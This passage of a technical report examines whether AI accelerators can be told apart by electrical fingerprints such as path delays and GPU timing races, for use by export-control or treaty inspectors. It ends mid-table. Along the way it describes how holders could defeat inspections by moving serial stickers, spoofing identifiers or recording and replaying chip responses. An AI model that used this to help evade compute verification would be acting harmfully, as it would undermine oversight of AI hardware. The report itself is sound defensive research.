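# Identifying individual AI accelerators by their intrinsic electrical fingerprints

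## What is an electrical fingerprint of a chip, and why would an inspector want one?

An electrical fingerprint is a pattern in a chip's electrical behavior that distinguishes it from other chips of the same design. No factory can make two chips exactly alike. Their transistors and wires differ slightly in dimensions and materials, which changes how fast signals travel, how much current leaks and which values the memory holds at power-up. Engineers have used such patterns for about two decades to authenticate smart cards and other small devices. More recently, researchers have proposed them for AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia.

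The proposal is meant to help an inspector decide whether an accelerator in a rack is the one on their list. Officials who enforce export controls already face this task, because the United States requires a license for sending advanced AI chips to China and checks on some buyers in other countries. Inspectors under a future treaty might face it too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe teams that would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to keep declared chips from leaving. They assume that the party trying to cheat could be a well-resourced state.

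A criminal case in New York shows how such a check can fail. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer and the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes. In their place the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for the manufacturer's compliance team. The team counted 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit, EconoTimes reported in December 2026 in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

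Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again when the US Department of Commerce inspected in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacking everything. A summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, adds that another defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

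The details about the replicas and the stickers come from the indictment, but one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since admitted helping to divert servers to China. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

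If the allegations are right, an inspector could have exposed the replicas without a fingerprint by plugging one in, because they did not work. Working substitutes are harder to catch. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 accelerators at each of two sites, secretly sells 1,000 of the 2,000, and trucks the rest from one site to the other ahead of the inspectors, with new stickers each time. Every machine would start, run at the right speed and carry the right label. To notice that the same chips were counted twice, the inspector needs an identifier that the operator cannot separate from the silicon.

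### Stickers, stored numbers and secret keys

The simplest identifier is the printed serial number. According to NVIDIA (2023), it is on a sticker on the card, with a bar code for machine reading. An inspector who relies on the sticker assumes that nobody has moved it.

Software can also read identifiers electronically. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its standard command-line tool, lists a board serial number and a UUID, a long number meant to belong to only one GPU. Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, so the manual recommends using the UUID or the GPU's position on the PCI bus, which connects the card to the computer. The position identifies only the slot, so it would be the same for any card placed there. The holder of the server controls the operating system and driver, and could install a version that displays whatever numbers are on the inspector's list. Bringing trusted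 software partly solves this problem, but serial numbers and UUIDs are not secret, so a device that imitates the chip's interface well enough can still report them.

A secret signing key is much stronger. The inspector's computer sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a private key, and the computer checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer vouches for. Replaying an old exchange fails because the random number is new each time. NVIDIA says that the factory fuses such a key into the silicon of its Blackwell GPUs, and that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a trusted circuit on the chip, the "root of trust", uses the fused key to establish the GPU's identity. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

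The inspector now assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip. Nvidia built the feature, which it calls Confidential Computing, to protect customers' data and code from others with access to the system. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that its design does not cover advanced attacks by an adversary who has the hardware. They name focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire a circuit at microscopic scale, and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract the key, but they report no extraction from an accelerator. The attack also has to leave the chip working, since a holder who ruins an accelerator to get its key no longer has a working chip to divert. Still, if the holder is a state with laboratories and thousands of chips to practice on, the inspector is relying heavily on the key having stayed inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart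 call protection of the key the main security issue in schemes where chips attest to their own location, because anyone with a copy could make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

A fingerprint comes from the working circuit, so there is no stored secret to copy. For that reason, Tee and Happel propose using fingerprints instead of keys when a remote server checks where a GPU is. Their proposal assumes that the holder cannot simulate or predict the chip's response well enough and quickly enough to do without the chip.

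### Where the differences come from

Chips made to the same design have small random differences, which engineers call process variation. A transistor is a switch that lets current flow through a channel when there is enough voltage on its gate. The gate voltage at which the channel starts to conduct, called the threshold voltage, depends on details that no factory controls atom by atom, such as how the microscopic grains of the metal gate are arranged, how thick the insulating layer is, and where a few stray impurity atoms sit.

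The transistor's dimensions matter too. In the H100 and H200, the channel is a thin upright fin. The fin's width and the length of the gate across it vary slightly because the printed edges are rough on the scale of nanometers. The wires vary in thickness because polishing each metal layer flat removes a little more copper in some places than in others. A thinner wire has a higher resistance, so a signal takes longer to get through it.

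The effects are small but measurable. Suppose, for illustration, that a transistor has a supply voltage of 0.75 volts and a threshold voltage of 0.30 volts. If the threshold is 10 millivolts higher, the difference between the two, which drives the current, shrinks from 450 to 440 millivolts, and the transistor switches 2 to 3 percent more slowly. Its leakage current when off depends exponentially on the threshold, and at room temperature it falls by more than a quarter.

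For fingerprinting it matters a good deal over what distance the variation extends. Some of it covers a whole die, the piece of silicon that carries one chip. Exposure, etching and film thickness drift slowly across a wafer, the disc from which the factory cuts the dies, and from one wafer to the next. All the transistors on a die then shift together, and the chip as a whole runs faster and leaks more than average, or runs slower and leaks less. Other variation separates transistors that sit side by side. Two neighbors with identical drawings, a fraction of a micrometer apart, still differ by chance. A rule known as Pelgrom's law gives the typical size of this mismatch:

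σ(ΔV) = A / √(W × L)

Here σ(ΔV) is the standard deviation of the difference in threshold voltage between the two neighbors, W and L are the gate's width and length, and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. With an illustrative A of 1 millivolt-micrometer, a width of 0.1 micrometers and a length of 0.02 micrometers, the formula gives a mismatch of about 22 millivolts. Halving both dimensions doubles the mismatch because smaller gates average over fewer grains and atoms.

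Die-wide variation makes a poor fingerprint because it yields only a few numbers per chip, such as overall speed and total leakage, and many chips share nearly the same values. Manufacturers also sort finished chips by speed and power before selling them, which makes chips within one product even more alike. Heat and supply voltage change these numbers too. Mismatch between neighboring transistors provides far more information because it varies randomly and independently for each pair among billions of transistors, and the factory cannot control the result.

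The fingerprint is hard to read because random differences between logic gates partly cancel along a path. Over 100 gates, the relative spread they cause in the total delay is only a tenth of the spread for a single gate. The die-wide shift does not cancel, so an instrument that measures only long paths, or the current of the whole chip, measures mostly this less distinctive variation.

### Intrinsic fingerprints and physical unclonable functions

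Chip designers can make a fingerprint easier to read by adding a dedicated circuit. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or method that turns process variation into a device-specific response, and a common version uses ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, which are gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Because the number is odd, the loop never settles and oscillates at a rate set by its own delays. The designer lays out many identical loops, and the circuit compares them in pairs, recording a 1 if the first loop is faster and a 0 if it is slower, so 128 pairs give a 128-bit response. The two loops in a pair sit close together on the die, so die-wide shifts and much of the effect of temperature cancel out.

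Intrinsic fingerprints need no added circuit because they use memory, logic and wiring that the chip contains for other reasons. Researchers also use the term PUF for methods that add nothing to the chip, such as reading the power-up state of ordinary memory.

A manufacturer must decide to include a designed-in PUF before production, so this approach cannot identify accelerators already in data centers. An intrinsic fingerprint can work on those, and Tee and Happel point out that a version needing only software could be used immediately. However, the signal is weaker and less well understood. Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its GPUs, and Tee and Happel developed their timing program by repeated trial and measurement, without a detailed model of what inside the chip produces the pattern.

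"Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, can deliberately build a second chip with the same pattern, but someone can still record a chip's response and play it back. Tee and Happel explain that if the inspector stored only one fingerprint per GPU, a holder could save the answer to the first check, move the chip, and send the saved answer at every later check. They propose using challenges, which are inputs that the inspector chooses and to which each chip responds in its own way. The inspector records responses to many challenges in advance and uses each challenge only once.

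Studies of intrinsic fingerprints have concentrated on four signals:

- Timing: signals take slightly different times to cross the same circuit on different chips, and either a test instrument or a program running on the chip can pick up the difference.
- Memory power-up values: when an ordinary on-chip memory cell receives power, tiny mismatches between its transistors tip it toward 0 or 1, and across many cells the preferences form a pattern.
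- Leakage current: transistors that are switched off still pass a little current, and the amount varies strongly with their threshold voltages.
- Electromagnetic emissions: the changing currents in a working chip radiate weak fields, whose strength and shape depend in part on the transistors and wires that carry them.

### From a reading to a decision

Whichever signal is used, the first step is enrollment, which means measuring the chip while its identity is certain and storing the result. Tee and Happel would do this before the chip is sold. An accelerator already in a foreign data center has to be enrolled on site, so a later match shows only that it is the chip measured that day, not that it is the chip the factory shipped under that serial number.

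A reading taken at inspection never exactly matches the record, because every measurement contains noise. The inspector needs to know how much difference to expect between readings of the same chip (the within-chip distance) and between readings of different chips of the same model (the between-chip distance). A fingerprint is useful to the extent that the within-chip distance is smaller than the between-chip distance.

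The example below uses invented delays, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), for five signal paths. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over the five paths, the same measure Tee and Happel use for their GPU readings.

| Reading | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | Path 5 | Distance from record | Result at threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, enrollment record | 102 | 97 | 105 | 99 | 101 | | |
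| Chip A, read again | 103 | 97 | 104 | 99 | 102 | 3 | match |
| Chip B, same model | 98 | 101 | 100 | 104 | 97 | 22 | no match |
| Chip A, read while hot | 106 | 101 | 109 | 103 | 105 | 20 | no match |

Suppose that earlier tests at a steady temperature gave within-chip distances between 2 and 6 and between-chip distances between 15 and 30. Any threshold between 6 and 15 separates the two groups, and the inspector picks 10. With that threshold, the inspector correctly accepts the repeated reading of chip A and rejects chip B. The last row is a false rejection, because the chip is the enrolled one but heat has slowed every path by 4 picoseconds and raised the distance to 20.

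In this example, the inspector can correct for the heat by subtracting each reading's average from its values. Chip A's hot reading then matches the record exactly, while chip B's is still about 21 away. The subtraction removes any change that affects the whole die equally and keeps the differences between paths. On a real chip, heat slows some paths more than others, so some error remains.

When distances between readings of the same chip overlap with distances between readings of different chips, no threshold avoids every mistake. Raising the threshold produces more false matches, where a different chip passes as the enrolled one, while lowering it produces more false rejections, which put innocent operators under suspicion. Tee and Happel found good separation among 24 H200 GPUs, though repeated readings of one GPU were occasionally far apart.

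The table shows verification, a one-to-one comparison. The operator presents the accelerator as chip A, and the inspector compares it only with the record of chip A. Inspectors usually do this when they check a rack against a list. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the inspector searches the whole database for a matching record. It is useful when a chip has no papers, for instance in a seized shipment. Identification is harder because each additional record is another chance for an accidental match. The search also always finds a closest record, even for a chip that was never enrolled, so the inspector needs to set a limit on how far away that record can be and still count as a match.

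## Can the delays of signal paths identify a chip?

At each tick of a processor's clock, a row of small storage elements called flip-flops releases the values it holds. The values pass through a block of logic gates, and another row of flip-flops stores the result at the next tick. A path is one route from a flip-flop in the first row, through a chain of gates and wires, to a flip-flop in the second. Its delay is the time a change of value takes to travel that route. In an accelerator running at 1.8 gigahertz, the clock ticks every 556 picoseconds, so a signal has to finish its path in less time than that, or the second row stores a wrong value.

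A standard approximation, the alpha-power law, gives the delay of a single gate and shows how process variation changes it:

t = k × C × V / (V − Vth)^α

V is the supply voltage and Vth the threshold voltage. C is the capacitance the gate has to charge, from the wire after it and the inputs of the next gates. The factor k depends on the transistor's dimensions and materials, and α is a constant between 1 and 2, about 1.3 for short modern transistors. In the earlier example, a threshold 10 millivolts higher slowed the transistor by 2 to 3 percent. By this formula, lowering the supply voltage by 10 millivolts, with the threshold unchanged, slows it by 1.6 percent. A small dip in the power supply can therefore change a delay about as much as the chance difference between two transistors, which is the main difficulty in reading a fingerprint from timing.

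The delay of a path is the sum of the delays of its gates and wires. An engineer with access to a packaged chip's test features can time whole paths, but can't time each gate and wire directly.

### Speeding up the clock until a path fails

The direct method is clock sweeping. UNM's *Hardware Trojans II* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, covers the technique and the test features it relies on. In outline it works like this:

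1. The engineer switches the chip into test mode. A serial connection called a scan chain then links the flip-flops, so that the engineer can shift a pattern of 0s and 1s into them through a few pins.
2. The engineer loads a first pattern and waits for the logic to settle.
3. A clock tick launches a second pattern, which sends a change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 along the chosen path. The other inputs of the gates on the way have to hold values that let the change through. Engineers call such a path sensitized.
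4. The next tick captures whatever value has reached the end of the path. The engineer shifts it out through the scan chain and compares it with the correct value.
5. If the value is correct, the engineer shortens the time between the two ticks a little and repeats the test. The interval at which the path first fails gives its delay, to within one step.

Suppose the clock period shrinks in steps of 5 picoseconds, and a path works at 515 picoseconds but fails at 510. Its delay is between the two, so Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor treat the step size as the measurement error in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection*. Repeating the sweep over thousands of paths produces a list of failing clock periods, which is the fingerprint.

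The engineer cannot time every path. On most chips the second pattern has to be either the first one shifted by one place along the scan chain or the output of the preceding block of logic, and some paths need a pattern that neither method can produce. Short paths are hard to time because they fail only at very high clock speeds, which disturb the power supply. If the chip has a second, separately adjustable clock for the capturing flip-flops, the engineer can avoid this problem by shifting that clock by tiny amounts without changing the clock speed.

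Signal paths that split and rejoin cause a different problem. A change may arrive by two routes at slightly different times, which can make the output flicker before it settles, and the order of arrival can vary from chip to chip. Someone trying to measure the delay of one route may therefore time the other. This matters less for identification, which only requires the same chip to give the same reading each time, but readings could be unstable if the two routes take almost equal time.

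### The first silicon PUFs and the use of ratios

In the early 2000s, researchers at MIT developed the idea of authenticating chips by their delays. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, argued that chips made from identical masks vary enough to tell them apart, and introduced the abbreviation PUF. They wanted a chip to give many responses, one for each challenge, whereas earlier identification circuits produced one fixed response per chip.

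The researchers tested the idea on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic and wiring the user can configure. They programmed the same circuit into the same positions on several Xilinx FPGAs, so the chips were copies of one design. Each chip had eight loops, each made of 32 buffers and an inverter. A signal took roughly 60 nanoseconds to go round a loop, and a counter recorded the number of rounds in about 21 milliseconds. Over so many rounds, a tiny difference in delay became a difference of many counts.

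The raw counts could not be used to identify chips. Warming a chip from 25 to 50 °C changed its loop frequency by 50,000 parts per million (5 percent), while chips differed from one another by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million after correction for such effects. The correction, dividing the delay of one loop by the delay of another on the same chip, cut the temperature shift to 100 parts per million. Repeated readings of the same ratio varied by about 30 parts per million.

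The formula for gate delay shows why ratios work so well. If two gates have thresholds of 0.30 and 0.31 volts, lowering the supply from 0.75 to 0.70 volts increases their delays by 8.8 and 9.2 percent, but the ratio between the delays changes by only 0.4 percent. Subtracting one delay from the other also works if the two paths are about equally long. If one is much longer, a slowdown that affects the whole chip also changes the difference, so a ratio is safer.

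Comparing paths within one die also removes the effect of chip-wide speed, which is too similar from chip to chip to tell chips apart in a large population. *A Physical Layer Analysis of Entropy in Delay-Based PUFs Implemented on FPGAs* (Plusquellic, Howard and colleagues, 2024) removes this effect by subtracting the chip's average delay from each path's delay, as in the earlier example with chips A and B, and dividing by the spread of the chip's delays. The results are then converted back to picoseconds using the average and spread of the whole population, which leaves the variation inside the die.

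Gassend and colleagues estimated from their measurements that the usable difference between chips was about 10,000 parts per million and the noise about 100. They calculated that one loop could supply 3.3 bits of identifying information, so ten loops could distinguish 10 billion chips. They extrapolated this from very few devices, as their plots compare only four FPGAs. The calculation also assumes normally distributed noise, which they acknowledge is not quite right. They did not count false matches or false rejections over a large set of chips.

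### Using paths that the chip already has

The loops in the MIT experiment existed only for measurement. Later researchers tried to measure the delays of circuits that do useful work, which is much closer to an intrinsic fingerprint. Most of their methods still need some extra logic.

HELP, short for Hardware-Embedded Delay PUF, times the paths inside an encryption circuit. In the 2024 study, Plusquellic and colleagues put part of the AES cipher on 20 Zynq 7020 FPGAs, which are made in a 28-nanometer process. They sent 1,403 pairs of patterns through the circuit and timed 50,015 paths. To time a path, they delayed a second clock, which drove the capturing flip-flops, in steps of 18 picoseconds until the flip-flops captured the correct value. They timed each path 16 times at a steady 25 °C and averaged the results.

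After the team removed the chip-wide part of the variation, the standard deviations for three example paths were about 38, 51 and 65 picoseconds. That is only two to four clock steps, so the averaging was essential. The study's 500 instances are copies of the same circuit at 25 positions on each of 20 chips. The team wanted to find out how much gates and wires each contribute to the variation, and the results provide little evidence of how reliably HELP could pick one chip out of thousands.

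HELP's developers also tested it for authentication on 45 Zynq chips, at temperatures from −40 to 100 °C and supply voltages up to 5 percent above or below normal. They turned the delays into bits and dropped the bits that lay close to the boundary between 0 and 1. Fewer than 1 percent of the remaining bits differed from the same chip's enrollment record, while 30 to 50 percent differed between chips, depending on the settings. Random bits would differ about 50 percent of the time. The gap is wide, but the sample is small and the developers had chosen low-noise paths.

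HELP is only partly intrinsic, because its developers had to build the encryption circuit in a special style that prevents flicker and doubles the number of inputs and outputs. They also needed the second clock and the control logic for the sweep. According to Sauer, Raiola and colleagues in *Sensitized Path PUF*, HELP's supporting circuitry takes up more area than the circuit whose delays it measures.

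Sauer and colleagues proposed a lighter design in 2017. Their software searches a circuit for pairs of paths that have nearly equal delays and that one pair of patterns can sensitize together. Two added selector switches choose which outputs are compared, and a small added element records the order of arrival as one bit. Because the paths' delays are nearly equal by design, process variation determines which signal arrives first.

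The tests were done only in simulation, on 19 circuits of up to about 100,000 gates. Each circuit had 1,000 virtual chips, and each chip was run 250 times with random noise. On average, 4.6 percent of the raw bits differed from the chip's usual answer. Error correction and repeated readings brought the errors to zero in the simulated runs. The results depend on the assumed noise and variation. The main runs assumed that gate delays vary by 20 percent between chips and by 3 percent between readings. When these were changed to 15 and 5 percent, nearly 10 percent of the raw bits differed.

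*Processor-Based Strong Physical Unclonable Functions with Aging-Based Response Tuning* (Kong and Koushanfar) derives signatures from a processor's timing, again with a small amount of added circuitry.

Methods that add nothing to the chip come mostly from research on hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that someone in the supply chain secretly adds to a design. An extra gate on a path slows it down, so a set of path delays can reveal tampering. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) simulated 990 genuine chips and 800 altered ones, each with 10,432 delays from an encryption circuit. The method detected every altered chip in which the Trojan changed a signal on its way through the circuit, even though those Trojans took up only 0.13 percent of the area. It needed more work for Trojans that only read signals without changing them.

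A fingerprint of this kind describes the design, so all genuine chips should share it. Jin and Makris had to allow for random variations of up to 7.5 percent in the simulated delays so that normal differences between chips would not raise an alarm. *On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans* describes a similar effort on real chips, using several copies of a custom 90-nanometer design and an added timer that resolved 25 picoseconds. Calibration and averaging removed nearly all the variation between chips, which an inspector trying to identify individual chips would want to keep.

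Still, the measurements carry over. In 2013, Exurville, Fournier and colleagues timed the paths of an AES circuit on an FPGA without adding a test circuit. They used an external tool to shorten a single clock cycle, and they also studied how the readings differ between dies.

The closest precedent for an inspector's problem came a year earlier, when *A zero-overhead IC identification technique using clock sweeping and path delay analysis* (Tuzzio, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) proposed identifying individual chips from their path delays with no added hardware. Mohammad Tehranipoor, a coauthor, led a project for the US Army Research Office that used clock sweeping to detect hardware Trojans. Tehranipoor (2015), in *Design-for-Hardware-Trust Techniques, Detection Strategies and Metrics for Hardware Trojans*, reports that the project ran the technique on a large number of Xilinx FPGAs.

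Nearly all the hardware results therefore come from FPGAs, which are the easiest case because the researcher chooses the circuit, knows every gate and wire in it, and controls the clock. An inspector examining an accelerator has none of these advantages.

### What an inspector would need from the manufacturer

The inspector would have to get into the chip's test mode, because without a scan chain nobody outside the chip can load patterns into its internal flip-flops or read them back directly. The New Mexico slides recommend fuses that disable test features after manufacturing, because an attacker could use those features to reach secrets such as encryption keys. An accelerator with a signing key fused into its silicon is an obvious candidate for such protection. If the manufacturer has blown the fuses, the measurement is impossible on chips already in the field, even with the manufacturer's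 help.

Getting the test patterns is a smaller obstacle. The software that computes them needs the chip's complete gate-level design, which only Nvidia and its close partners would have for an Nvidia accelerator. But Nvidia could hand over a few thousand patterns without disclosing the design. The inspector would not need to know which path each pattern exercises, as long as the readings are repeatable.

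Clock control is harder on accelerators because their signal paths are short. Plusquellic and colleagues explain their timing with an example path that takes 4.18 nanoseconds, about eight times an accelerator's whole clock period. If process variation changes the delay of a 500-picosecond path by 1 percent, chips differ by 5 picoseconds, and a clock that adjusts in 18-picosecond steps would give the same reading for most of them.

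External test equipment cannot place two clock ticks arbitrarily close together, so the sweep would probably have to use the accelerator's own clock generator, which the manufacturer's firmware controls. The ordinary speed settings would not help, because manufacturers leave a safety margin and a healthy chip should not fail at any supported speed. The inspector would also have to keep the supply voltage constant, because accelerators adjust it as their workload changes and a shift of even 10 millivolts matters.

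Factory records probably do not contain the path delays needed to identify a chip. Manufacturers usually run delay tests at one fixed clock period, and a pass shows only that each tested path is fast enough for that period. To enroll accelerators by path delay, Nvidia would have to add production tests at a range of clock periods and keep the results for each chip.

The same test access is also a security risk, because the chip's holder could use it. Sauer and colleagues warn that an adversary who can reach the test circuitry might measure the delays and work out the response. In 2002, Gassend and colleagues examined a related attack by timing all 4,096 paths through a simple 12-stage circuit and fitting a model that only adds up the delays of the parts. The model's error per step was 5 to 30 parts per million, about the size of the measurement noise.

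They argued that errors would accumulate in larger circuits and that more complicated circuits would resist such modeling. But a holder with enough time to sweep an accelerator could record its delays, sell the chip, and use a computer to supply the expected answers. Nvidia could reduce this risk by unlocking test mode only during inspections, but the scheme would then depend on another secret key.

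As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have identified a modern AI accelerator by measuring the delays of its internal paths. Recent work on delay-based fingerprints still centers on purpose-built circuits. *TroPUF* (2026), for example, studies how Trojans could compromise them. Some papers use "intrinsic" more loosely than this report does, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) applies the word to ring oscillators and other circuits that a designer has to add. The existing timing results for GPUs come from ordinary programs that run on the chip and need no test mode.

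## Can a program tell identical GPUs apart?

In small tests, a program has told identical GPUs apart. In May 2026, Tee and Happel reported that a program lasting about three seconds picked the right chip out of 24 Nvidia H200s in 98.8 percent of runs, and every time when they ran it twice. They rented the GPUs through a cloud provider and needed no test mode, design files or instruments. This is the most direct evidence so far that data-center accelerators have readable fingerprints. It is less clear what the program detects. It could be process variation, the set of computing blocks that the factory switched off, or some property of the server around the GPU.

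Most published results use one of two techniques. A program can time one computing block while the others are nearly idle, or it can make the blocks race each other and record their order of arrival. Both techniques came from web privacy research into the risk that a website could recognize a visitor's computer even after the visitor deletes all cookies.

### Timing one unit while the others idle

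A GPU contains many copies of the same computing block. Nvidia calls its blocks SMs, and Intel calls its own, which are smaller, execution units. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, compared the speeds of these blocks from inside a web browser. Their page uses WebGL, the standard interface through which websites draw 3D graphics, and works as follows:

1. The page asks the GPU to draw a set of points, for example 16, all at once. For each point the GPU runs a short program that computes its position. The graphics software spreads these short programs over the execution units in nearly the same order every time.
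2. For one chosen point, the program does a long calculation. For all the others it returns a fixed position immediately.
3. The drawing is complete only when the last unit has finished, so the total time is almost exactly the time that the one busy unit needed.
4. The page records that time, chooses another point and repeats. The resulting list of times is called a trace.

In one setup the researchers stalled each of 16 points 11 times, which gave 176 timing measurements per trace. When they plotted 50 traces from each of two PCs of the same type, they could see the difference between the PCs by eye.

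A faster version keeps several units busy at once and tries every combination, or 2^10 = 1,024 for 10 points. It also measures how the units slow each other down. Intel's GPUs, for example, have fewer special math units than execution units, so execution units that need them at the same moment have to queue.

The team tested 88 devices in nine groups of the same or nearly the same model. The PCs in each group came from one order, ran the same system image and were in the same temperature-controlled lab, while the phones were in a remote test lab run by Samsung. A machine-learning program trained on labeled traces then had to identify which device had produced a new trace. The team timed the drawing in up to three ways: by waiting for the screen to refresh, by using the processor to time a hidden drawing, or by using the GPU's own timer.

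| Device | GPU | Number of devices | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy achieved, lowest to highest by timing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-3470 PC | Intel HD 2500 | 10 | 10.0% | 36.3% to 93.0% |
| Intel i5-4590 PC | Intel HD 4600 | 23 | 4.3% | 15.2% to 63.7% |
| Intel i5-8500 PC | Intel UHD 630 | 15 | 6.7% | 42.2% to 55.5% |
| Intel i5-10500 PC | Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0% | 70.0% to 95.8% |
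| Apple Mac mini | Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0% | 46.9% to 73.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 | Mali-G71 | 6 | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Mali-G72 | 6 | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | Mali-G76 | 8 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 | Mali-G77 | 6 | 16.7% | 92.7% |

Accuracy was better than guessing for every group, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the method. For the same ten i5-3470 machines, accuracy was 93 percent with one timing method and 36 percent with another. The GTX 1650, the device in the table most similar to a data-center accelerator, had the highest accuracy, 95.8 percent, when timed with the GPU's own timer. Enrollment was much slower than the three-second H200 program. Accuracy approached its peak at about 500 traces per device, which took about 17 minutes per chip at about two seconds per trace.

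To find the source of the signal, the researchers swapped parts between two of the i5-3470 PCs. They first swapped the hard drives, so that each computer ran the other's operating system, driver and browser. The program still recognized each machine by its processor. Then they put the drives back and swapped the processors, which have the GPU built in, and the identification moved with the processors. So the signal came from the chip and not from the software or the rest of the PC, at least for these two. The chip's CPU cores, which ran the browser, could also have contributed to the timing.

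Other tests in the 2022 study were less encouraging for an inspector:

- Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference to the results. The team did not test outside that range, and a busy accelerator runs much hotter. They did not control the GPU's supply voltage either.
- After a reboot, accuracy on the i5-3470 PCs was 50.3 percent. Some machines kept a stable fingerprint, while the fingerprints of others changed significantly at each restart.
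- A program trained on one release of the Chrome browser, version 80, was right about 90 percent of the time on other builds of that release and about 60 percent of the time on version 81. Training on traces from several versions brought accuracy back to about 90 percent.
- For 24 days the team took repeated readings from 21 of the i5-4590 PCs, restarting the browser each time. Accuracy stayed above guessing but below the level in the table, and with Chrome it declined slightly.

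The reboot result matters most because a reboot doesn't change the transistors. If the reading changes after a reboot, part of it must come from something other than the transistors.

### Thousands of computers outside the lab

Laor and colleagues also ran the method on the computers of volunteers who installed a browser extension. Between January and July 2021 they collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 devices. They couldn't train a classifier on every computer beforehand, so they used a neural network that converts each trace into a point in an abstract space, with traces from the same device close together. To recognize a device, the program finds the stored point nearest to that of the new trace.

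With one earlier collection per device on file, the nearest stored point belonged to the right device 5.44 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for a random guess. With ten on file, accuracy rose to 9.22 percent. Both results are far better than chance, but far below what an inspector needs. The comparison with chance also overstates how well the method tells identical GPUs apart, because the volunteers had many different GPU models, and a program that recognized only the model would also beat a random guess.

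The distances between traces give a better idea of how much the method detects beyond the GPU model. More than 90 percent of the devices reported the same graphics hardware and driver description as at least one other device, and the largest such group had 534 members. Traces from two devices in the same group were closer together than traces from devices in different groups, and traces from a single device were closer still, so the traces do carry some signal specific to the individual device. But a small share of pairs of different devices also had low distances, and the researchers warned that relying on distance alone might wrongly link an unacceptable number of devices.

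The longer journal version of *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, July 2026) added an analysis of how the fingerprints age. The average similarity between a device's first reading and its later ones declined slowly but remained high for more than 130 days. Browser updates also lowered it a little. By comparison, the average similarity between different devices was 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a lenient standard because most of those pairs have different GPU models. An inspector would need to know how similar two chips of the same model are, and whether any individual chip drifts much faster than the average.

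The same data provide one of the few published error rates for a one-to-one check, in this case whether a computer really had the graphics hardware it reported. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 99 percent of false claims (a false match rate of 1 in 100), only 19.4 percent of true claims passed, a false rejection rate of about 80 percent. At 99.9 percent, 9.0 percent passed. The check was for a type of GPU, which ought to be easier to confirm than an individual chip.

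### Racing to a shared counter

Timing from a browser is noisy because the timer, the operating system and other programs all add variation. A race between threads does not need a timer. It uses the atomic increment, an operation that reads a number in shared memory and adds 1 to it in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. Each thread therefore gets a different number, and the numbers show the order in which the threads arrived.

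Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, turned this into a fingerprint called AtomicIncrement. They used WebGPU, a newer browser interface that lets web pages run general computations on a GPU. Their program identified a device correctly 70 percent of the time in a pool of 500, where guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. In a robustness analysis with more than 2 million fingerprints, accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. The 70 percent is much better than the 2021 field result, though the pool was smaller. How well the result carries over to a hall full of identical accelerators depends on how many of the 500 devices shared a GPU model.

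Tee and Happel adapted AtomicIncrement for data-center GPUs. Their program first warms up the GPU, and then the SMs race through many rounds. In each round:

1. A random-number generator, started from a seed that the inspector supplies, selects one thread in each SM. Only these threads take part, so an SM never competes with itself.
2. Each selected thread waits for a short delay, also derived from the seed and different for each SM.
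3. The thread increments the shared counter and stores the number it received.

At regular intervals the program makes all SMs wait for one another, which further shuffles the order. At the end it joins the stored numbers from all the SMs into one list. A different seed gives a different list. This is the basis of the protection against replayed answers, discussed in the section on whether an inspector could rely on a match.

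The invented example below shows why the delays help tell chips apart. Four SMs send requests to the counter, and the travel time, given in clock ticks, varies slightly by SM and by chip.

| | SM 1 | SM 2 | SM 3 | SM 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay set by the seed | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Chip X, travel time | 205 | 212 | 208 | 210 |
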